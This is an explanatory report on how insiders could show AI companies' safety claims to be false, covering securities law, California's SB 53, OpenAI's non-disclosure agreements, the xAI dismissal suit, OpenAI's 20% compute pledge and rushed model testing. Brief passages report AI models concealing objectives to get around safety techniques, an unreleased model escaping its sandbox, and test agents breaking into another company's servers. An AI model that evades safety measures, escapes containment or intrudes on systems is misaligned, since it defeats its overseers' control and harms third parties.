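xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of a listed company in a different way. It merged with the social media platform X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026, according to a former engineer's lawsuit, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX went public in June. A false statement about Grok, xAI's chatbot, could now mislead SpaceX's shareholders, but it would have to be material to a company that also launches rockets. SpaceX has made that easier to argue, because it pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, as O'Brien reported.

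Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. These warnings make it hard to argue that Anthropic hid the danger from shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company is still "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. That may be fair criticism, but it would be a weak misstatement claim, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%.

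A more specific record would be more useful to an insider. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Such a warning can mislead if the decline has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a filing that presented the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk, although Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. If Anthropic's staff had recorded a decline in its ability to measure alignment before October 2026, that record would be direct evidence of whether Anthropic's warning was misleading.

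A stock market listing also changes which employees are protected. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects employees from being dismissed or punished only if they had already reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, and it extends to subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts. Employees of Anthropic and xAI therefore gained protection for internal complaints in 2026. Both Acts cover fraud and related offences, so neither protects someone who reports only that a model is dangerous.

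### OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox published agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. In June one or more current or former employees complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on 1 July their lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for an investigation. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley and reported on it on 13 July.

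KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations.

| Alleged term | Why it would discourage a report |
|---|---|
| A ban on disparaging OpenAI, with no exemption for reports to the SEC | Reporting fraud could itself breach the agreement |
| OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The company would learn of the report first and could refuse |
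| Confidentiality for the agreements themselves | An employee could not show a regulator the unlawful terms |
| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee would lose the financial reason to report |

Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the letter also alleged employees had to tell the company about their communications with regulators.

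The main rule at issue was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) points out that such rules apply to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements in which departing employees gave up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's agreements allegedly included the same term.

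OpenAI's employees alleged that the company's contracts were unlawful, so the text of the contracts was the proof. They did not have to prove what any executive knew, that the contracts contradicted a public statement, or that OpenAI had silenced anyone. The SEC brought its first case under the rule, against the engineering company KBR in 2015, without knowing of any employee whom KBR's agreement had stopped from reporting. An outsider with a genuine copy of the contracts could check most of the OpenAI complaint in an afternoon, which makes it easier to verify than any of Haugen's complaints.

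The contracts prove much less about safety. Kohn (2024) explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint also sought an investigation of any misconduct that employees "may have been intimidated from disclosing". A restrictive contract shows that OpenAI could have hidden misconduct, but not that any occurred. The rule is also narrower than the employees' worries about AI. A company could comply by letting staff report securities fraud to the SEC while still forbidding them to warn the public about a dangerous model.

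OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Her statement addresses the first of the four allegations but not the ones about consent, confidentiality or awards. In their letter, the lawyers had asked the SEC to review OpenAI's current efforts to comply as well as its past agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They also wanted OpenAI to show the SEC every contract with a non-disclosure clause, tell past and present staff about their right to report, and pay fines.

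On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other term that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Stephen Kohn, the employees' lawyer, called these requests "not sufficient" to undo the effect on the company's culture. Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 August with three questions, to which he wanted answers by 15 August:

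- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms, and could it supply the new agreements?
- How many employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and had OpenAI allowed it?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had each ended?

The answer to the second question would show whether OpenAI had applied the consent clause. But a low number would be hard to interpret, because the clause might have discouraged people from asking for consent.

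Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, which may mean only that it acknowledged receipt. The SEC does not appear to have issued a public order against OpenAI over the agreements. The clearest result is therefore the change to OpenAI's departure process, though that may have been due more to the public reaction to Vox's report in May than to the complaint.

### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

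California was the first US state to pass a safety law for the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An insider who relies on SB 53 doesn't have to identify an investor or a consumer whom the company misled.

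California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The Act also bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement "about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the Act's name for a safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made "in good faith" and was "reasonable under the ...".

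Each term has a technical definition. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

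- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The definitions don't cover a lie about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health, or one about a capable model trained with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and frontier developer.

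Within those limits, SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5 on state of mind. The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so sincerity alone is not a defence. Zuckerberg could answer Haugen's complaint by saying he had told Congress what he believed. An AI executive who sincerely called a model safe after ignoring failed tests could still put the company in breach of SB 53. Legislators added the exception by amendment, according to a California Assembly analysis.

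SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Breaking the framework is a violation even if the company never claims to have complied, so an insider may not need to point to a contradictory statement. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. That gives insiders a dated public document to compare with the original test records. But because the company writes its own framework, it can make the commitments vague enough that they are hard to violate.

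It may also matter which document the company claims to have followed. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and has had a separate Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. A false claim to have followed the Responsible Scaling Policy might fall outside the ban on misstating compliance with the framework, but it could still be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

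The penalties under SB 53 are small. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the first ban, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they break it. The Act also does not define how to count violations, which can determine the size of a penalty, as it did in New Mexico's cases against Meta. If a court counted a false statement as one violation, the maximum penalty would be roughly 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its offering.

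The LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a real danger for interviews and essays, which companies can stop producing, but less of a problem for frameworks and risk summaries, which large developers must publish.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the Act. An employee who reports a false statement as a violation of the Act therefore doesn't have to show any danger. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports,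 so some of the terms OpenAI allegedly used would be unlawful under California law too.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

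SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who comes across a false safety claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists in its list of recipients. If an employee went to both the government and a newspaper, as Haugen did, the Act would protect them for reporting to the attorney general but not for giving documents to the newspaper.

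### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bill gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a suspected breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

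The EU's AI Act deals more with what companies tell the regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for, among other things, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to its requests. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, that would be $1.8 billion, far more than the penalty for one violation in California or New York. Since that month, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

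### The engineer whom xAI dismissed

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He later reported to Jimmy Ba, one of its founders, who dismissed him on 15 September 2025. Kim, who had recently become president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned public offering. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

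Most of Kim's complaint is about the dangers of Grok. Kim says he warned in January 2025 that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and in July he proposed strengthening tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that Ba replied to such concerns with "AI safety is useless". Kim also studied racial and political bias in Grok, and in August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination. He was due to present his work to the company's leaders the week he lost his job.

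The complaint also alleges false statements, but with far less detail.

| Alleged false statement | What Kim says was true | What the complaint lacks |
|---|---|---|
| In August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a model, Grok Code 1 | EU rules required testing that Ba wanted to avoid | The words Ba used, the recipient and any document |
| xAI blamed bad code after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 | Clumsy instructions, meant to correct a supposed bias, caused it | An internal record of the cause |
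| xAI told consumers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate | The models were too distorted to meet basic standards | A quotation from any advertisement or announcement |

None of these would succeed as a misstatement claim in its present form. The two explanations for Grok's praise of Hitler may not conflict, since a chatbot's instructions are part of its software. The allegation about Grok Code 1 is the most serious, but the Commission had no power to fine model providers at the time. Kim's best evidence is probably the August 2025 report. Ba received a copy, and Kim later presented the findings to Musk, so it could show what both men knew if xAI afterwards described Grok as unbiased, but the complaint quotes no such description. The complaint also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his directives, which would help Musk if anyone accused him of knowingly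 misleading investors about safety.

Kim doesn't have to prove any of these statements false, because he is suing over his dismissal. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports something to a superior with reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a breach of the law. He can therefore win without showing that Grok helped anyone build a weapon or that xAI broke the laws he had in mind. But a warning about danger alone is not enough, so his lawyers had to connect each concern to a law. They cite a federal ban on distributing certain information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction for his concern about weapons. For bias, they cite a California provision that people "should" not face discrimination from AI systems, which reads more like a policy than a prohibition.

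SB 53 would have suited part of Kim's case better, but Newsom signed it two weeks after the dismissal. A reasonable belief that Grok posed a specific and substantial danger of helping with a biological weapon would have been enough, without any other breach of the law. His work on racial bias would still have fallen outside the definition of catastrophic risk. His earlier warnings might also have been excluded, because the law protects only certain employees and he led work on research tools before joining the safety team full-time in July 2025.

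### The proposed federal law

AI employees have no federal equivalent of these protections. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would forbid employers to punish people for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. The bill's definition of a violation includes failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, so an employee could report such a danger without presenting it as investor fraud.

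The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

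## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team called Superalignment and pledged 20% of its compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, to the problem the team was working on. This is OpenAI's best-known safety promise, and one of the few from AI companies that include a number. In May 2024 insiders said that OpenAI had not kept the pledge, and that summer the company said it was still keeping it. Although a number should make a promise easier to compare with internal records, it is hard to tell who was right because OpenAI never made clear what the 20% was a percentage of or when it was due.

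### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged computing power to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. It first wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the announcement, it gave the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

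OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, and the company expected these methods to fail once people could no longer follow what the model was doing. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave itself four years to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, test whether it could be trusted, and run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. The plan needed a lot of chips, since more chips would mean more automated researchers. In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment".

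In interviews that summer, Leike told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the compute "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered as well as those it could already use. He also said that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", so a team that specialised in scaling up methods might use much of it.

When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more chips, Leike said that depended on how things went and that the work might need much less than 20% or a lot more. He said OpenAI had wanted a figure large enough to show it was serious, but a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether it could still develop leading models.

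Many people understood the pledge as larger than it was. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI was giving over 20% of its computational resources, but did not mention the cut-off date. The South China Morning Post reported that the company was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. OpenAI's word order makes this mistake easy, because "over the next four years" comes straight after "secured to date".

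### The end of the team and the evidence of a shortfall

In mid-May 2024, ten months after Superalignment began, Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", and said that the research was getting harder and harder to do (CNN, 2024).

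Leike was well placed to know whether his team was struggling for compute, and he made the claim under his own name. But he gave no percentage, and a team with ambitious projects could struggle with either 2% or 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

Four days later, Fortune published a more specific account, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They said OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. According to them, the team's share of the regular budget was far below 20%, and senior staff routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. All the sources agreed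 that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity.

The only published figure for the team's share came almost two years later. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the New Yorker, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They reported that the team had received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary of their findings does not specify whether this was a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of everything OpenAI was running at the time. The investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei left OpenAI well before the pledge, so his notes can't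 be the source of the figure. Sutskever stopped working at the company in November 2023, so he would have had first-hand knowledge of only the first few months after the pledge.

Different people could know each part of this story.

| Fact | Who could know it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI pledged | Anyone | The announcement |
| OpenAI refused the team's requests for chips | Team members, McGrew, Murati | The requests and the replies |
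| The team's share of OpenAI's compute | Someone who knew both the team's budget and the company's total | The quarterly compute budgets |
| All spending on superintelligence alignment | Someone who could see every team's usage | Usage records for each project |
| What OpenAI intended in July 2023 | The executives who approved the pledge | Plans and emails from before the announcement |

The refusals are the best-supported of the disputed facts, because team members experienced them directly. The percentage is less certain. Researchers know how many chips they have, but they need the company's total to calculate their share, and colleagues may repeat one another's estimates. Compute that other OpenAI teams used for superintelligence alignment would also count towards the pledge, but nobody has publicly reported how much they used.

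### OpenAI's response

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach that emphasized testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. This approach moved away from the kind of research the pledge was meant to support.

The five U.S. senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 about its non-disparagement agreements also asked whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes.

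Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the senators that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV. He also maintained in his letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. On 1 August Altman posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to putting at least a fifth of its computing resources into "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* (2024). Neither man said what share of its computing resources OpenAI had used for safety so far.

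OpenAI had grounds to say that the pledge was not limited to the new team. Its 2023 announcement said it expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike had explained this publicly long before the dispute. But the purpose of the compute had changed. In 2023 OpenAI pledged it to superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" could include those existing efforts. He also left out the words "secured to date", so his version sounds more generous than the original even though it is easier to fulfil.

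The pledge could be much easier to meet if OpenAI counts training models on people's ratings of their answers as safety work, because it might then reach 20% without any additional research on superintelligence. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a project for probably more than a hundred people in many teams. He also said that this training, the main technique for that work, makes models a lot more commercially valuable.

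### What a fifth could amount to

Let C be the amount of computing that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do in a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company's capacity later grows to 3C.

- A fifth of C, spread evenly over four years: 0.2C ÷ 4 = 0.05C a year
- The same amount as a share of current compute: 0.05C ÷ 3C = 1.7%
- A fifth of current compute: 0.2 × 3C = 0.6C a year

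The most generous interpretation therefore requires 12 times as much compute each year as the even spread. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Compute due each year | Share of current compute, if that is 3C | Would 1–2% of current compute be enough? |
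|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever it has at the time | 0.6C | 20% | No |
| A fifth of C, every year | 0.2C | 6.7% | No |
| A fifth of C in total, spread evenly | 0.05C | 1.7% | Only near the top of the range |
| A fifth of C in total, mostly in the fourth year | 0.01–0.02C for three years, then 0.14–0.17C | 0.3–0.7% for three years, then 4.7–5.7% | Yes, until the fourth year |

The reported share breaks OpenAI's pledge if the company meant to provide the 20% every year, but it may be consistent with the pledge if the company meant 20% in total.

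The even spread is a weaker defence than the table suggests, because it depends on OpenAI's compute growing rapidly. Current compute would have to be 2.5C for 2% of it to equal 0.05C, and 5C for 1% to equal that amount. The team existed for only ten months, and C included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, so the company may have been running less than C for some of that time. If current compute was C, the even spread comes to 5% of it, more than twice the top of the reported range. Unless other teams were doing much superintelligence alignment, OpenAI was probably behind an even schedule when it disbanded Superalignment.

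The age of the hardware may make the shortfall worse. If the 1–2% is a share of chips, and an old chip does a third of the work of a newer one (an illustrative figure), a team whose old chips make up 2% of the total has about 0.7% of the computing power.

OpenAI's best defence is that it always meant to spend most of the compute late. Leike gave this some support in 2023, when he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to spend the compute wisely. He expected the research problems to take about two years, after which the rest would be mostly engineering. That would explain why a team might not ask for many chips at first, but not why OpenAI refused the requests the team did make.

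Waiting also reduces the share of its compute that OpenAI would need to use to meet the pledge. If it has ten times as much compute in the fourth year as it had secured when it made the pledge, it could deliver the entire promised amount with 2% of that year's compute. The four years run until July 2027, so if OpenAI promised a total over that period, nobody can yet show that it has broken the pledge.

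### A broken promise or a false statement

Even if OpenAI broke the pledge, it did not necessarily lie when making it. A company can sincerely promise chips to one team in July, then give them to another in December because its products need them. A misstatement claim requires a statement that was false when made, which for a promise means that the company did not intend to keep it or already knew that it couldn't. The investors suing Meta had a similar problem when they challenged statements of opinion.

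Five of Kahn's sources said the problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then reinstated him. They said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source, however, said the problems had existed from the start. A decline after November would suggest that OpenAI made the promise in good faith and the team then lost its only effective advocate. A shortage from July onwards would fit better with a promise that nobody in charge planned to keep, although it might also mean that OpenAI was short of chips.

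OpenAI's announcement named Leike and Sutskever as its authors, and they were going to use the compute. Leike seems to have believed the pledge, since he told Wiblin it showed that OpenAI was "actually really serious about this problem". But other executives could refuse the team's requests, and an insider would need to document their intentions. A compute budget from June 2023 that left no room for the pledge would be strong evidence, as would an email in which an executive described the 20% as publicity. Kahn's sources and Leike described what happened afterwards, which is much weaker evidence of what those executives were thinking.

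The statements OpenAI made in the summer of 2024 are easier to test than its original pledge. By then it had a year of usage records, and in saying that it was upholding the commitment, it was describing the present as well as the future. If an internal report from July 2024 showed that all safety work received 3% of compute, with no plan to increase it, Kwon's assurance to the senators would look misleading, whatever OpenAI had intended a year earlier. An insider with such a report would have a better claim than one who tried to prove that the original pledge was insincere.

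Altman used the phrase "as we said last july" to describe a pledge of compute to safety in general, but the announcement had pledged it to superintelligence alignment. Anyone can check this error without internal records. Still, few people would have decided differently if he had quoted the pledge correctly.

Securities law is a poor fit for this dispute. An investor who wants growth might be glad that OpenAI used its chips for products instead, so it would be hard to argue that the shortfall was material. California's SB 53 fits better, but it took effect only in 2026. It would apply if OpenAI misleadingly repeated the pledge now and the research counts as part of how the company manages catastrophic risk.

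### What would have made the pledge checkable

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity with four additions:

- **A denominator.** OpenAI would state the amount of compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, counting chips by the work they can do so that it could not fill the quota with old ones.
- **A schedule.** A minimum for each quarter would show a shortfall within months instead of in 2027.
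- **A definition of the work.** A list of eligible projects would settle whether product training and the monitoring of current models count.
- **A usage record open to an outsider.** Someone independent would compare the chips each project used with the promised amount.

For example, OpenAI could have promised superintelligence alignment research at least 0.0125C in every quarter until July 2027, which adds up to a fifth of C over the four years. It could also have promised that a named auditor would publish the result. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their total compute secret, but the auditor could see the total in confidence and publish only the percentage.

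A pledge like this would still measure only how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI could meet it by running useless experiments, and Leike himself worried about wasting the compute. But if the company kept refusing a team's requests, the team could at least cite a published minimum.

### Later figures and commitments

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% more compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, roughly the same percentage as in its earlier pledge.

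This is an estimate of ongoing compute use, not a commitment. It is also a percentage of the task's own compute rather than of the total. If a task takes 100 units of compute and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses a sixth of the total, or 16.7%. Under the 2023 wording, this monitoring would probably not count towards the pledge, because watching today's models is not research into aligning superintelligence. Under Altman's wording, it would count. Monitoring a workload the size of C for one year would take 0.2C, which is the entire pledge if OpenAI meant a fifth of C in total. Outsiders would need OpenAI's usage records to check this figure too.

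OpenAI has made at least one commitment that anyone can check, though it concerns directors, not compute. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general requiring its nonprofit to appoint, within a year, one more director who does not sit on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, accepts that this met the minimum requirement but complains that only two of the 11 directors are now independent of the for-profit. Both sides can agree on the facts because the agreement set a number and a date, and the appointment was public. Chip usage is not public, so a compute pledge would be as easy to check as this one only if OpenAI also had to give its usage records to the attorney general or an auditor.

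## AI safety promises compared with what insiders and investigators report

Unlike OpenAI's compute pledge, most of the AI safety promises that insiders have disputed don't contain a number, so the argument is usually about what a word such as "safe" or "monitored" committed the company to. Until the summer of 2026, the evidence against these promises came mainly from employees, many of them anonymous. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. In November, California sued OpenAI, partly for misleading the public about how closely it controlled such tests.

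### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024. The company had said it would not release any model that presented a "high" or "critical" risk on any of its safety measures. It and other AI companies had also made voluntary commitments to the White House on independent safety testing. A White House spokeswoman said President Biden expected the companies to meet those commitments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

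Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Their anonymous source said the teams pleaded with Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but said this date could not move. Google was due to present new AI features on 14 May, and OpenAI wanted to go first.

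According to an earlier report, the testing took one week. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. The Decoder reported that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said the team had done all the tests on a compressed timeline, and that this was "just not the best way to do it". This account is more useful because the speaker, though also anonymous, was close to the work and criticised the company while supporting it on the main point.

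The nine days of testing alone do not support a misstatement claim, because OpenAI had never promised a minimum length. A promise to finish the tests before launch would be easier to check, but accounts conflict on whether they were finished. Kahn and colleagues' sources said the testing was not entirely complete or verified by 13 May, although the team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. A dated test log would show which account is correct.

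The dispute over "persuasion", a model's ability to change people's minds, comes closer to a contradiction. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk. After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and told others at the company that it might be "high". OpenAI's own rule barred the release of a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

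The order of events helps OpenAI. If the researcher got the higher result only after the launch, the "medium" rating did not contradict anything the company knew when it announced the rating. An insider would need to show that OpenAI repeated the "medium" rating after the people responsible for it had accepted the higher one. Both sets of test results, with their methods, would do much to settle this. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is poor evidence about persuasion, because people who come to believe a conspiracy theory through a chatbot are unlikely to report it as a safety problem.

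Former staff and outside testers have since made the same complaint about OpenAI's other models. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, according to the Sun Journal. In April 2025, eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to a summary of their accounts by TechBriefly (2025). Testers had six months with the older GPT-4 and discovered some of its concerning abilities only after two. This is the best reason to think that the length of testing matters, because a nine-day test would miss a problem that takes two months to find. These are criticisms of OpenAI's practice, and showing that it contradicted the company's public statements would require comparing it with a specific claim about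 how thorough the tests were.

### Shane Jones's letters about Microsoft's image generator

On 6 March 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to a committee of the company's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the FTC. Jones (2024) published the letters as *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*. They concern Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that makes images using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones told the FTC that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for everyone, including children of any age, while "internally the company is well aware of systemic issues".

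Anyone with access to Copilot Designer at the time could easily have reproduced most of Jones's evidence. He reported that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexualised woman. He sent the board more than 200 troubling images.

Jones relied largely on his own warnings to show what Microsoft knew. He had reported the problems to the company's Office of Responsible AI, met senior managers and written a post on an internal channel that got more than 70,000 views. An employee's written report from the time can be used in a later claim to prove that the company had heard the allegation, but not that it agreed.

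OpenAI's public report on DALL-E 3 in October 2023 had also described the tendency to sexualise women. That makes it hard for Microsoft to claim it didn't know about the fault, but it also means the fault was already public. Jones answered that parents and teachers needed a warning in the product itself.

The public statement is the weak part of Jones's claim. Jones quoted a slogan from Microsoft's Super Bowl advertisement, "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device.", which describes who can use the product, not whether it is safe. The Android app's "E for Everyone" rating is better evidence, because an age rating is meant to inform parents about what a child will see. Jones had asked Microsoft to change the rating to "Mature 17+", but the company had not done so.

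Jones's letter to the board describes a second, probably stronger contradiction. Microsoft had said publicly that it had "established robust internal reporting channels to properly investigate and remediate any issues". Jones found an email address that forwarded messages to five employees, with no tracking number and no known deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the Office of Responsible AI did not pass on reports about the product. "Robust" is puffery, but the channel could not "remediate any issues" if reports never reached the people who could fix them.

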